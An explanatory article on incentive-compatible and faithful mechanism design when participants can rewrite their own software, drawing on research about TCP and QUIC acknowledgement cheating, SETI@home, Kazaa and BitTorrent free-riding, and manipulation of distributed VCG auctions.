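# Incentive-compatible mechanisms when participants can modify their own software

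## What incentive compatibility promises and what it assumes about software

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested people or firms who each have private information. In an auction, for example, the seller would like the item to go to whoever values it most, but only the bidders know those values, and a bidder who expects to gain by misreporting may well do so. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions into an outcome and payments. It is incentive compatible when following the rules is each participant's best response, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's good character.

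Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have applied this theory to networks, where part of a mechanism often runs on the participants' own machines. Participants can change the programs on those machines. The classical proofs do not account for this, and it is not obvious how much of them still holds when participants do it.

### Truthful reports

The formal vocabulary is small. Participant $i$ has a type $\theta_i$, its private information, such as what an item is worth to it. It reports some type $\hat\theta_i$, true or false. An outcome rule $f$ maps everyone's reports to an outcome, including any payments, and a utility function $u_i$ measures how good that outcome is for $i$ given its true type. Where money changes hands, utility is usually the value of what a participant gets minus what it pays. Parkes and Shneidman (2004), in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves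 Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as strategyproof when

$$u_i(f(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}); \theta_i) \;\ge\; u_i(f(\hat\theta_i, \theta_{-i}); \theta_i)$$

for every participant $i$, every true type $\theta_i$, every false report $\hat\theta_i$ and every combination $\theta_{-i}$ of reports from the others. The left side is what $i$ gets by telling the truth and the right side is what it gets by lying. Because the inequality holds whatever the others report, $i$ has no reason to guess at their reports, or to spend anything on finding them out.

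The second-price auction is the standard example. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 7 and 4 and all bid honestly. The first bidder wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Any other bid above 7 would give it the same result, since its own bid doesn't set the price. A bid below 7 would lose it the item and the gain of 3. The second bidder could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to it. The third would lose 6 in the same way.

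The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends this to almost any joint decision in which participants can make payments. Let $k$ stand for a possible choice (who gets which item, say) and $v_i(k)$ for the value that participant $i$ reports for it. The centre, meaning whoever runs the mechanism, picks the choice $k^*$ with the highest total reported value. Participant $i$ then pays

$$p_i = v_i(k^*) - (V_N - V_{N-i}).$$

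Here $V_N$ is the total reported value of $k^*$ to all $N$ participants, and $V_{N-i}$ is the highest total that the others could reach if $i$ were absent. The bracketed term is the amount that $i$'s presence adds to the total, and $i$ receives it as a discount on its reported value. In the auction above, $V_N$ is 10 and $V_{N-1}$ is 7, so the first bidder pays 10 − (10 − 7) = 7. The second bidder gets nothing and the total is 10 with or without it, so it pays 0 − (10 − 10) = 0.

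Subtracting the payment from $i$'s true value leaves $i$'s true value for $k^*$, plus the others' reported values for $k^*$, minus $V_{N-i}$. The last term doesn't depend on $i$'s report, so $i$ does best when the sum of the first two is as large as possible. The centre maximises that sum if $i$ reports its true value, so honesty is optimal.

Sellers can be paid on the same principle. Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and colleagues, in *A BGP-based Mechanism for Lowest-Cost Routing* (2002), applied it to the separately owned networks that make up the Internet, each of which bears some cost for carrying other networks' traffic. In their example, a packet can cross two intermediate networks with costs of 2 and 1, or a single one with a cost of 5. The first route is cheaper by 2, so each network on it receives its declared cost plus 2, making the payments 4 and 3. If the network whose true cost is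 1 declares 2 instead, it still receives 3, because the route's apparent saving falls by 1. If it declares more than 3, the traffic takes the other route.

### The obedient centre

In all of these arguments, a participant decides only what to report. A separate centre gathers the reports, finds $k^*$, computes $V_N$ and every $V_{N-i}$, announces the result and collects the money. The proofs assume that the centre follows the rules and that each report reaches it unaltered.

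Both conditions matter. Ng, Parkes and Seltzer (2003) point out in *Strategyproof Computing* that a second-price auction degenerates into a first-price one if the auctioneer cannot commit to charging the second-highest bid. A bidder with a value of 10 would have to expect to pay nearly 10 if it bid 10, so it would bid less. The published rules have not changed, but doubt that the auctioneer will follow them is enough to remove the bidders' reason to bid honestly.

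On a network, the same doubt applies to the participants, who may relay one another's bids, store shared records or do some of the arithmetic. The proof for the sealed-bid auction doesn't cover any of these jobs.

### Software as a strategy

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan: it specifies what to do in every situation that could arise. A program is such a plan because it specifies an initial state, how to update that state as messages arrive, and when to send messages. In *Faithfulness in Internet Algorithms*, Shneidman, Parkes and Massoulié (2004) apply this idea to systems whose designer distributes a default client. The client is the strategy the designer proposes, and a participant who edits the code is choosing a different strategy.

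The default client usually gives its user few choices. An auction package might accept only five possible valuations, for instance, or might devote some of the user's processor time to handling rivals' bids. These limits are code on the participant's machine. Once the participant can replace that code, its strategies include every program the machine can run, limited only by which messages the outside world will accept. A designer who studies only the options on the screen will therefore underestimate how many ways participants can misbehave.

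Changing the software takes effort, and Shneidman, Parkes and Massoulié expect a self-interested participant to do it only when the gain outweighs that effort. Changing a command-line setting is easier than editing a configuration file, which is easier than altering the compiled code. But only one skilled person has to alter the code. Once that person shares the altered client, everyone else has to do little more than download it. A design that relies on the difficulty of tampering must therefore deter even the most capable and motivated user.

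A participant could in principle interfere with the application software, the operating system it runs on, or the hardware and its firmware, so designers still have to assume that some of these are left alone. Shneidman and colleagues ask designers to declare which parts they assume to be obedient, for example by asserting that nobody will find it worthwhile to rewrite a network card's firmware. That assertion may well be right, but it depends on how much effort and money the rewrite would take, which can change.

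Allowing for all these programs calls for a different equilibrium condition. Parkes and Shneidman write $s_i$ for participant $i$'s strategy, which now covers the computation it performs and every message it sends as well as its report. The designer supplies a suggested strategy $s_i^*$, the specified program. An outcome rule $g$ maps everything the participants do to an outcome. The specified programs form an ex post Nash equilibrium when

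$$u_i(g(s_i^*(\theta_i), s_{-i}^*(\theta_{-i})); \theta_i) \;\ge\; u_i(g(s_i'(\theta_i), s_{-i}^*(\theta_{-i})); \theta_i)$$

for every participant $i$, every alternative program $s_i'$ and all possible types of $i$ and of the others. In words, nobody gains by running something else, even knowing everyone's private information, so long as the others run what the designer gave them. A distributed mechanism with this property is a faithful implementation.

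The proviso about the others makes this promise weaker than strategyproofness. In the sealed-bid auction, honesty is the best response to any bids, including foolish ones. Hardly any program could be the best response to every other program. If a neighbour's altered client discards messages it should forward, a participant that waits for them, as specified, may do much worse than one that doesn't. The chapter *Distributed algorithmic mechanism design*, by Feigenbaum, Schapira and Shenker, likewise treats a different notion of equilibrium as one of the concessions needed to do without a trusted centre.

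The ≥ sign also permits ties, so Parkes and Shneidman assume that participants are "self-interested but benevolent", meaning that they run the specified program when they are indifferent. This assumption is fairly harmless when a participant only has to report information, because telling the truth takes no more effort than lying. But computation uses electricity and time, and if the utility function accounts for them, a participant who would get the same outcome either way is no longer indifferent and prefers to skip the work.

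### How the question arose

Researchers studied tampering with messages before they studied tampering with computation. Monderer and Tennenholtz (1999), in *Distributed Games*, observed that economists had tacitly assumed that every participant had a private line to the centre. On a real network, one bidder's message may pass through another bidder's machine, which gives the relaying bidder more strategies. It can read the message, destroy it, or change the bid inside to the lowest one allowed. In the auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, a first bidder who relays the second bidder's message could cut the price from 7 to 4 without misreporting its own value. Monderer and Tennenholtz add that standard encryption may not prevent this.

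Their remedy works on any network that stays connected when any single machine drops out, since each participant then has two routes to the centre with no relay in common. The participant draws a random string of bits and combines it with its type by exclusive-or, an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ. It sends the random string along one route and the combined string along the other, and the centre recovers the type by combining the two again. Neither string alone reveals anything about the type to the machine that relays it. A relay can still substitute another string, but it must do so without knowing the type. If all types are equally likely, the type the centre recovers is also equally likely to be any of them, so the relay gains nothing on average. If the messages that arrive could not have come from participants following the protocol, the centre cancels the whole transaction.

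When a rival's possible values are not equally likely, a relay can gain by replacing the rival's message with a random one. Suppose the rival has a high value with probability 3/4 and a low value with probability 1/4, coded as a single bit. Substituting a random bit lowers the chance of a high rival bid to 1/2, which benefits the relay. Monderer and Tennenholtz prevent this by using two bits. They assign three of the four possible strings to the high value and one to the low value, and the sender picks at random among the strings that match its value. All four strings are then equally likely, so substituting a random string leaves the chance of a high bid at 3/4. Using this method, they show that any outcome a standard mechanism can implement can also be implemented by a protocol on such a network.

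This is a strong result about relaying, but it holds only on average over the other participants' types, which is weaker than the ex post condition requires. It also assumes that the centre follows the rules and does all the calculating.

*Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) starts from the concern that protocol designers had always assumed computers would act as instructed unless they were faulty or malicious, whereas computers on the Internet belong to different owners and will probably serve those owners' interests. Its framework nonetheless keeps the mechanism separate from the participants, who choose strategies while the mechanism computes outputs and payments. Nisan and Ronen deliberately left the question of how a distributed system would carry out that computation for later research. According to Shneidman and colleagues, the paper closes by referring to the "set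 of problems" that come with implementing a mechanism in a network.

Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and colleagues ran into these problems because Internet routing has no centre. Their payment scheme extends the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks already use to exchange routes. Each network keeps a table of prices for the intermediate networks on its routes. It sets every entry to infinity at first, then lowers the entries as its neighbours send their own tables, until they settle at the VCG prices. In the simplest billing arrangement, the network that sends a packet also records what the others are owed. For the packet described earlier, the correct entries are 4 and 3. If the sending network also pays, its owner would prefer a program that enters 2 and 1.

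The scheme is strategyproof, so no network gains by misstating its cost. But the networks also run the algorithm, and at the end of the paper Feigenbaum and colleagues ask "what is to stop them from running a different algorithm" with prices that suit them better. They explain that earlier work did not face this question. Nisan and Ronen's mechanism was a central device, separate from the participants. In earlier work on sharing the cost of a broadcast, the computation was spread over a network, but the self-interested parties were users who did not control its machines. In routing, the self-interested networks run the computation themselves. The paper's only answer is that signed and verified messages would make all forms of cheating detectable, but this would require new infrastructure.

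### Self-interest, accident and malice

Computer scientists already had a well-developed theory of machines that don't follow their instructions. It divided machines into obedient ones and Byzantine ones, which may do anything, including harm others without benefiting themselves. The participants in a mechanism fit neither description, because they depart from the protocol only when they benefit from it. Shneidman (2008), in *Rationally Motivated Failure in Distributed Systems*, treats this as a kind of failure distinct from chance and malice, and finds early instances in altered software for TCP, the protocol that governs most Internet data transfer, and for SETI@home, a volunteer computing project.

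A system that must withstand malice has to hold up against every program an attacker could write, while accidents are usually handled by detecting them and recovering. A designer can prevent self-interested deviation by removing the motive for it. Shneidman calls such failures entirely predictable and avoidable if the designer has a correct model of the participants and is free to change the system.

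A correct model of what participants want is hard to build. Among the users of the file-sharing system BitTorrent, Shneidman and colleagues imagine some who want their file as fast as possible, some who want to avoid uploading, and some who want to keep others from getting the file. Other users can't distinguish the last group from attackers, though its members are pursuing a consistent goal. Participants may also value prestige. An equilibrium proof covers only the preferences that the designer wrote into the utility function, and the ex post condition also assumes that all the other participants are running the specified program. A crashed machine or a vandal breaks that second assumption just as a cheat does, and the proof then no longer guarantees that the remaining participants do best by following the program.

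## Free-riding with altered software in file sharing, volunteer computing and TCP

Most of the evidence that people alter their software for private advantage dates from 1999 to about 2010, and the measurements reflect the software and connections of that period. The evidence comes from systems that ran partly on participants' own machines and had rules that decided things like download speeds and places on a leader board. Few people would have called these systems mechanisms at the time. In 2025, researchers also found one of TCP's old weaknesses in the protocol that is replacing it.

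### TCP receivers that acknowledge data early

A computer sending a file over TCP breaks it into segments, and the receiver acknowledges the segments that arrive. The sender can't directly measure how busy the network is, so it relies on these acknowledgements. It allows more data in transit as they come in, and less when segments go missing. If everyone follows this rule, connections that share a crowded link should get roughly fair shares of it.

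Savage, Cardwell and colleagues (1999) showed in *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* that TCP's congestion control depends on the receiver's honesty. Their slides on the work suggest why people had not worried about this. Cheating takes both a motive and an opportunity. The owner of a web server could send data too fast but has little reason to. Someone browsing the web would like faster pages, but a browser only receives data, so it seemed to offer no opportunity to cheat.

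The browser's machine controls the server's speed through its acknowledgements. Early in a connection, the sender adds up to one segment to its allowance for each acknowledgement of new data. A receiver that acknowledges a 1,460-byte segment in three parts therefore gets three increases instead of one. With $M$ acknowledgements per segment, the allowance grows by a factor of $M+1$ in each round trip, compared with a factor of 2 for an honest receiver. Starting from one segment, a receiver using $M = 3$ raises the allowance to 64 segments after three round trips, compared with 8 for an honest receiver.

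Another edit makes the receiver send extra copies of the acknowledgement that signals an out-of-order segment, and the sender answers each copy with more data. A third makes the receiver acknowledge data before it arrives, so the sender speeds up. The receiver then risks losing data, because the sender won't resend a missing segment if the receiver has already acknowledged it.

According to Shneidman, each edit took between 11 and 45 lines of code. The altered receiver worked against every popular operating system, although the first trick failed against Linux 2.2 and the second against Windows NT 4. It fetched most web pages in two round trips. Other people's connections on the same link slowed down, while the cheater's did not. In one early experiment, a single download saturated the researchers' university network. They speculated that widespread use would cause congestion collapse, in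 which the Internet carries so much traffic that little of it gets through.

That hasn't happened, and Shneidman inferred in 2008 that the edits had not caught on. This evidence is indirect, but it fits with the "high-performance" TCP drivers he found vendors selling to gamers and file sharers, which seemed to use only milder techniques.

Senders can defeat the first two edits by counting the bytes acknowledged and ignoring surplus copies of acknowledgements. To prevent early acknowledgements, Savage and colleagues proposed attaching a random number to each segment and requiring the receiver to return the running sum. A receiver that hasn't yet got a segment can only guess its number. They argue that misbehaving would then only slow the receiver's own download, so it has no incentive to try. But the receiver needs new software too, and a selfish receiver won't install an option that limits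 its speed, so they suggested giving less service to receivers without it.

QUIC, the newer protocol, allows a simpler defence. A server can occasionally skip a packet number, and a client that acknowledges the skipped number shows that it is acknowledging packets it has not received. The standard says that servers "may" skip numbers. Navarre and Bonaventure (2025), in *MAY is not enough! QUIC servers SHOULD skip packet numbers*, tested 16 server implementations and found that 11 never did. In a controlled setting, their client raised the bit rate of some servers more than 200-fold.

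*Defending QUIC from acknowledgement-based DDoS attacks* (2025) describes the fix at Cloudflare, one of the affected companies. Its servers now skip packet numbers at random, at intervals that depend on how much data they allow in transit. If the allowance is 100 packets, the next gap falls between 70 and 220 packets ahead. Go's *quic* code includes a similar defence. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness, and it worried more about deliberate attempts to overload servers than about users seeking faster downloads. Twenty-six years after Savage and colleagues published the problem, most of these implementations still lacked an optional check that protects other people's traffic as well as the server's.

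### Scores that the client reports about itself

SETI@home used client software on volunteers' computers to search radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life. The client downloaded some data, analysed it and uploaded a finished "work unit", for which the server awarded points on a public leader board. The points had no other value. In early versions the server did not check that the client had done the work, so some users altered the client to upload junk labelled as finished.

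Shneidman and Parkes (2003), in *Rationality and Self-Interest in Peer to Peer Networks*, attribute this to the high value that such users placed on their rank. About 10% of users later named the competition as their main reason for taking part, a motive that a designer would have missed by assuming that volunteers cared only about the science. The altered client spread through websites, chat sessions and e-mail. It produced wrong results, and the project then had to spend computing time verifying users' calculations.

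Kazaa, a file-sharing program, made a similar mistake by relying on each user's own client to report the user's participation level. Users with high levels were more likely to get good service from others. Within two years, people had released modified clients that claimed a high level regardless of what the user had contributed. Kazaa could not check these claims the way SETI@home could repeat a suspicious calculation, because it had no record of uploads between strangers. Shneidman reports that the modified client eventually dominated the official one and that free-riding came to dominate the network. The resulting decline in service contributed to the loss of millions of users.

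Users of Gnutella, another file-sharing network, could free-ride on that scale without tampering with the software, because it let them download without sharing anything. Sharing used up bandwidth and carried some legal risk, and Adar and Huberman found in 2000 that about 70% of users shared nothing. As Levin, Spring and Bhattacharjee point out in *Systems-Compatible Incentives* (2009), the network gave them no incentive to share. These users ran the program unmodified, so a proof that everybody would run the specified program would not have prevented the free-riding.

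### How BitTorrent trades

Bram Cohen designed BitTorrent to reward uploading and avoided Kazaa's mistake by having each client measure what its neighbours actually send. The publisher of a file divides it into pieces. A server called the tracker gives each newcomer a random list of other participants who want or have the file. The participants, together called a swarm, exchange pieces until each has the whole file.

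A BitTorrent client keeps many connections open but uploads over only a few, which are called "unchoked". While it still lacks pieces, it follows a tit-for-tat rule, unchoking the $k$ neighbours that are sending it data fastest and revising the list at regular intervals. A newcomer has no pieces to offer and would never make anyone's list, so each client also uploads to one extra neighbour regardless of what that neighbour has sent. This "optimistic unchoking" gets newcomers started and helps the client discover faster partners.

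Seeders are participants who already have the whole file. They need no pieces from anyone in return, so their clients upload to whichever neighbours can download fastest. The default client keeps running after a download finishes, so its user becomes a seeder until they close it.

Tit-for-tat therefore applies to only some of the traffic. Seeders and optimistic unchoking provide data without requiring uploads in return, so a client that gets enough data this way does not need to upload.

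In 2004, Shneidman and colleagues read the default BitTorrent client, about 5,700 lines of Python, to look for changes that would benefit a participant. They traced the code backwards from a successful download and marked each step that a participant could influence. They found several such changes in about eight hours. A participant could register with the tracker under several identities to collect more optimistic unchokes. It could also drop a connection and reopen it, because the default client placed new connections halfway up the queue for the next free slot. Each change took fewer than 100 lines of Python and a few hours' work.

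The most dramatic edit they tested made the client claim to have every piece of the file and send garbage to anyone who asked. The victim's client checked each piece before saving it and threw the garbage away, but it had already counted the traffic towards the sender's speed. In the experiment, an ordinary newcomer relied on optimistic unchoking for about ten minutes and reached at most 30 kilobytes a second. When the same machine sent garbage, it was downloading good data much faster than that within two minutes. A client that gave credit only for pieces that passed the check would remove this particular advantage.

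### What one altered client gained

Locher, Moore and colleagues built BitThief in 2006 and described it in *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*. The client never uploads any real data, but it could still download entire files. Levin and colleagues describe its main idea as connecting to as many seeders as possible. Having more connections also gets a client more free slots through optimistic unchoking. If each neighbour shares one free slot evenly among 50 connections, a client with 50 such neighbours holds one free slot at a time on average, while a client with 500 holds ten. Locher and colleagues report high download rates even in swarms without seeders.

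BitTyrant, by contrast, does trade, but it uploads as little as it can in return for what it downloads. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues describe how they made it in *Building BitTyrant, a (more) strategic BitTorrent client* (2007). To get onto a neighbour's list, a participant only has to upload slightly faster than the competitor in $k$th place, and it gets nothing more for uploading faster than that. The default client divides its upload capacity about evenly among the neighbours it serves, so it gives some of them more than it needs to.

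BitTyrant estimates how fast each neighbour would upload in return and the lowest upload rate that would get it to do so, then favours the neighbours that return the most per unit uploaded. With 15 kilobytes a second to allocate, for example, it would choose three neighbours that each return 20 for 5 over one that returns 30 for all 15, and so receive 60. It lowers its upload rate to neighbours that keep reciprocating and raises it when a neighbour stops. These changes are to the client's policy and leave the protocol as it was. On live swarms, a BitTyrant client with an upload capacity of 1 megabit a second improved its download performance by a median of 70%.

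The following year, *BitTorrent is an Auction* (2008) explained this success by treating upload speed as a bid. The highest bidders win a share of the neighbour's capacity, so the best bid is just above the losing one. The paper proposes replacing the cut-off with proportional shares. If a client has upload capacity $B$ and neighbour $j$ has recently sent it data at rate $b_j$, neighbour $i$ receives

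$$B \cdot \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}.$$

Suppose $B$ is 60, neighbour $i$ sends 10 and all the others together send 20. Then $i$ receives 20. If $i$ cuts its upload to 5, it receives only 12, so there is no longer a threshold it can stay just above. Splitting itself into several identities doesn't help either, because their shares add up to the same amount.

Within the paper's game-theoretic model, a client that follows the proportional rule for dividing bandwidth is strategyproof. In tests on a local cluster, in live downloads and on PlanetLab, a network of research machines, it also downloaded faster when it faced standard BitTorrent and BitTyrant clients. People might therefore adopt this altered client for selfish reasons, and it would reward others for contributing. But in the same experiments, a participant that under-reported which pieces it held kept its neighbours interested for longer,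 so even under the proportional rule a participant could benefit from editing the code that announces its pieces.

### What happened when many used one

A free-rider's speed depends on other people's uploads, so the results for one altered client are a poor guide to how a swarm full of them would perform. In PlanetLab experiments where 80% of the swarm were free-riders, compliant clients' downloads took up to 430% longer. A music video that would have taken ten minutes to download took nearly an hour. In a swarm of only BitThief clients, the publisher would have to supply every copy itself, the burden BitTorrent was supposed to spread.

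With BitTyrant the conflict between private and common interest is less obvious, since its users still upload. Its developers found that an individual gained by switching to it whether or not the other participants had switched, yet when everyone used a strategic client, the swarm's average performance could fall below what it was with the default client. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Average performance can fall because people running the default client upload more than their own downloads require, and others benefit from this surplus, which BitTyrant finds and can withhold. Since switching benefited the individual, BitTorrent's default client was not an equilibrium strategy for people who cared only about their own speed.

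Attempts to fix the problem focused on the data that participants gave away. A "super-seeder" sends a participant one block, then waits to send more until it detects that another participant has the block too, which suggests that the recipient passed it on. Levin and colleagues approve of the principle but note that a cheat can evade this version by inventing identities or colluding with a friend.

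Some BitTorrent communities kept a central record of how much each member had uploaded and downloaded across many swarms. This gave members with poor ratios a reason to keep seeding after a download finished. Locher and colleagues argue that these communities also gave people many incentives to cheat. The record relied on figures reported by the members' own clients, and by 2007 a program called GreedyTorrent let users alter those figures. Kazaa had the same weakness, and it would remain in these communities unless the count came from someone else or from hardware that the member could not alter.

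### The cost of writing and copying an altered client

Let $c$ be the cost of writing an altered client, $g$ the gain to each person who runs it and $a$ the cost of installing a copy. Someone who writes it purely for their own use will do so only if $g > c$. If $n$ people run it, their combined gain after costs is

$$n(g - a) - c.$$

If an edit takes effort worth 500 to write and gives each user a benefit worth 2, nobody would write it just for their own use. But if copies are free to install and 300 people run it, they gain 600 in total, 100 more than the effort of writing it. The break-even point is 250 users. This calculation excludes effects on other people. If each copy also slowed other people's downloads, causing harm worth 3, the 300 copies would cause harm worth 900.

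The author still bears the whole 500 and, as a user, gets back 2, so something else has to make up the difference. Vendors of TCP drivers could charge for them, and hobbyists may earn prestige. For BitThief and BitTyrant the reward was academic. ETH Zurich's *BitThief* began as a by-product of the research paper, and one of its programmers worked on it for a master's thesis. Anyone can copy BitThief's source code as it stood in January 2007, so later users don't have to bear $c$ themselves.

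Once an altered client is in circulation, $g$ only has to exceed $a$, but $a$ can be more than the trouble of downloading the client if users don't trust its author, who is a stranger with their own interests. gHacks' *Bittorrent client Bitthief spies on users* (2007) relayed a TorrentFreak report that BitThief was collecting data about its users. For someone downloading films illegally, this data collection might well outweigh the upload bandwidth saved.

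### Why most people kept the default client

BitTorrent kept working even though these edits were easy to make. Shneidman and colleagues suggested that some users may have thought altering the client was too much effort, but that more likely most didn't know they could follow a different strategy. The program also did what its users wanted. It had few settings and started automatically when someone clicked a link, and Cohen credited much of its success to this simplicity.

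The client's defaults also led people to contribute without deciding to. Large downloads took a long time, so users left the client running in the background, and it kept uploading after the download finished. Goodwill is hard to measure because, on the network, a user who has forgotten to close the program looks the same as one who leaves it open out of generosity. Shneidman and Parkes allow for both explanations, suggesting that such systems survive because enough users are obedient or enough enjoy providing a common good.

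Gnutella and Kazaa are more revealing, because the selfish choice in each was easy. Gnutella users could free-ride by simply sharing nothing, and about 70% of them did. Kazaa users only had to install a different client, and that client eventually dominated. Neither case is a clean test of goodwill, because some Gnutella users may have had no files to share, and Kazaa users may have had other reasons to prefer an unofficial client, such as avoiding the advertising software bundled with the official one. Still, the 30% or so who shared on Gnutella did it for no reward and at some risk, so a minority did act out of goodwill. The effort of switching and ignorance of the alternatives probably did more than goodwill to keep people on BitTorrent's default client, and a well-publicised, trustworthy alternative could remove both obstacles.

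Levin and colleagues add that goodwill may have little effect even when people have it, because their software determines whom they serve and how fast. Someone who picks a client for faster downloads may know nothing about its effect on strangers, and online they don't feel the social pressure that they would in person. Levin and colleagues therefore think it safest to design systems that work correctly and efficiently even when every participant is selfish.

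## Why a truthful auction can fail when the bidders compute the result

Nobody had proved that people would do best by running the official Kazaa or BitTorrent client. In a second-price auction, bidders provably do best by bidding their true values, but the auction can still fail if they also compute the result. Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 7 and 4 and report these values honestly to a centre, which then asks their machines to calculate who wins and what the winner pays.

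The example uses a single item to make the cheating easier to follow, but the centre could compute that result itself with little effort. Sharing the work makes sense when there are many items and bidders want particular combinations of them. Three bidders can divide ten items among themselves in 59,049 ways, and twenty items in about 3.5 billion.

### How the winner can avoid paying

To apply the VCG rule, the centre needs the best allocation overall, worth $V_N$, and the best allocation with each bidder $i$ left out, worth $V_{N-i}$. Parkes and Shneidman describe a general way to have the bidders find them. The centre sends all the reports to every bidder. The bidders run whatever distributed algorithm the designer prefers and send back candidate allocations, and the centre picks the best candidate for each problem. When it values a candidate for the problem without $i$, it ignores anything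 the candidate gives to $i$.

If everyone runs the specified program, one of the candidates gives the item to the second bidder, so $V_{N-1}$ is 7 and the first bidder pays 7, as before. But suppose the algorithm assigns the problem that excludes the first bidder to that bidder's own machine, and an altered client there finds this allocation but doesn't report it. The best remaining candidate is the winning allocation, which is worth nothing to the other two bidders. $V_{N-1}$ is then computed as 0, and the first bidder, despite reporting its value truthfully, pays 10 − (10 − 0) = 0 instead of 7.

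After paying, participant $i$ is left with

$$v_i(k^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(k^*) - V_{N-i}.$$

The classical proof treats $V_{N-i}$, the highest total value the others could get without $i$, as fixed. When $i$ helps compute this value, every unit by which $i$ understates it gains $i$ one unit. The gain is limited because the winning allocation $k^*$ is always a candidate for the problem without $i$, so $V_{N-i}$ can't appear lower than the total value $k^*$ gives the others. This means $i$'s payment can't fall below zero.

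A losing bidder already pays nothing, but it can still gain by winning the item if it can suppress enough candidate allocations. If the second bidder kept the centre from seeing any allocation that favours the first, $V_N$ would appear to be 7 and $V_{N-2}$ to be 4, so the second bidder would win and pay 4 for an item worth 7 to it. The first bidder's manipulation only reduces the seller's revenue, while this one also gives the item to a bidder who values it less.

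### Reports, messages and computation

In a faithful implementation, no participant benefits from such an alteration as long as the others run the specified program. Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, prove that a mechanism has this property by sorting a program's externally visible actions into information revelation, message passing and computation. In their example, a group of organisations wants to pick the most powerful machine on their network for a heavy job. Each machine announces its power, forwards the others' announcements and helps to calculate the winner. An administrator who would rather keep a machine free could understate its power, drop announcements or change the calculation.

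An action is information revelation if its only effect is to disclose something, true or false, about the participant's type. Any deviation from it must have the same effect as running the specified program with a different type. Message passing is forwarding a message unchanged. Computation is any other action that can affect the outcome. In the routing scheme of Feigenbaum and colleagues, a network reveals information when it declares its cost, passes messages when it relays other networks' declared costs, and computes when it updates its price table.

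Actions are easy to misclassify. Solving one problem if your value is high and another if it is low is computation, although it looks like answering a question about your value, because a participant could send back a wrong solution, which the specified program would not do for any type. Reporting which bundle of goods you would buy at given prices only discloses preferences, although it may take a lot of computation, because a bidder who gets the answer wrong looks the same as one with different tastes.

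Each kind of action has its own compatibility condition. A mechanism is incentive compatible, in a narrower sense than before, if it has an equilibrium in which no participant gains by revealing information differently from how the mechanism specifies. Communication compatibility is the same condition for message passing, and algorithm compatibility is the same condition for computation. A faithful implementation needs all three to hold in the same equilibrium. Otherwise, participants might report their types honestly but drop each other's messages in one equilibrium, and relay every message but lie about their types in another.

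Checking each kind of action separately can also miss combinations. Suppose the first bidder relays the second bidder's bid to the centre and also calculates the price, and the centre cancels the sale if the price doesn't match the relayed bid. If the second bidder bids 7 and the first bidder changes only the relayed bid or only the price to 4, the centre detects the mismatch. But if the first bidder changes both to 4, they match, and it pays 4 instead of 7.

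### Extending the classical proof

Shneidman and Parkes rule out such combinations with stricter conditions. A mechanism has strong communication compatibility if a participant never gains by deviating from the specified message passing, whatever it reports and however it computes. It has strong algorithm compatibility if a participant never gains by deviating from the specified computation, whatever it reports and however it handles messages. The auction with the relayed bid lacks both. For instance, once the first bidder has altered the bid, it does better by altering the calculation to match.

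If both conditions hold and the corresponding centralised rule is strategyproof, the mechanism is a faithful implementation. To see why, let $U_i(r, p, c)$ be participant $i$'s utility when its program handles revelation by $r$, message passing by $p$ and computation by $c$, while everyone else runs the specified program. Call the specified parts $r_i^*$, $p_i^*$ and $c_i^*$. Then for any altered client $(r', p', c')$,

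$$U_i(r', p', c') \;\le\; U_i(r', p_i^*, c') \;\le\; U_i(r', p_i^*, c_i^*) \;\le\; U_i(r_i^*, p_i^*, c_i^*).$$

The first inequality holds because, under strong communication compatibility, switching to the specified message passing doesn't make $i$ worse off. The second holds because, under strong algorithm compatibility, neither does switching to the specified computation. Participant $i$ now relays and computes correctly but may still lie. By the definition of information revelation, its lies have the same effect as reporting some false type $\hat\theta_i$ to a trusted centre. Since the centralised rule is strategyproof, $i$ does at least as well by reporting its true type, which gives the last inequality.

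This argument works only if the lies are consistent, meaning that a single false type could account for all of them. If a network told one neighbour its cost was 2 and another that it was 5, no single report to a centre could reproduce that. Designers therefore have to check for inconsistent statements or make them impossible.

Strong compatibility can be hard to prove for a whole protocol because there are so many combinations of programs to check. Shneidman and Parkes suggest splitting the protocol into phases, with a checkpoint at which someone certifies the result of one phase before the next begins. If participants have ten possible programs for each of four phases, the proof has to cover 40 programs instead of 10,000 combinations. The checkpoints add messages and computation.

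Any participant can alter their client by giving the specified program a false type as input. If the specified programs form an ex post Nash equilibrium, this change never benefits the participant, whatever types the others have, so the centralised rule must be strategyproof. Parkes and Shneidman conclude that only strategyproof rules can have faithful implementations of this kind. A first-price auction, in which bidders gain by shading their bids, can't have one, however the work is distributed.

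### Why the other bidders' software matters

In a strategyproof auction with a trusted centre, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. Shneidman gives a simple example without the centre, in which two people use a distributed VCG protocol to bid for a car. The first sends an honest bid to the second, whose altered client declares its owner the winner and stops without comparing the bids. The proof that honesty is optimal assumes that the bids are compared, so it does not apply here.

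*Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort, 2013) gives a numerical example in which two participants must settle on a common number. The first participant's cost is the squared distance from 1, and the second's is the squared distance from 2. They respond to prices that a leader adjusts until they agree, and each then pays a tax equal to the other's cost. The second participant's altered client negotiates as though its target were 3 but reports its true cost at the end. If the first participant runs the specified program, they settle on 2, and its cost plus tax is 1 + 0 = 1. If it instead negotiates as though its target were 0, they settle on 1.5, and its cost plus tax falls to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

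Running the specified program is therefore a mistake for the first participant, because the second negotiates using one target and reports its costs using another, which the specified program would never do. Tanaka and colleagues cite a general result that faithful execution can be a dominant strategy only if every program a participant could run is the specified program for some type. Participants who can rewrite their software can run programs outside that set, so designers settle for ex post Nash equilibrium.

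Shneidman proposes an intermediate standard, $k$-partial ex post Nash equilibrium. It requires the specified program to be a participant's best choice as long as at least $k$ others run it, no matter what the rest do. When $k$ is 1, one other compliant participant is enough. This is much more realistic in practice, but also harder to achieve.

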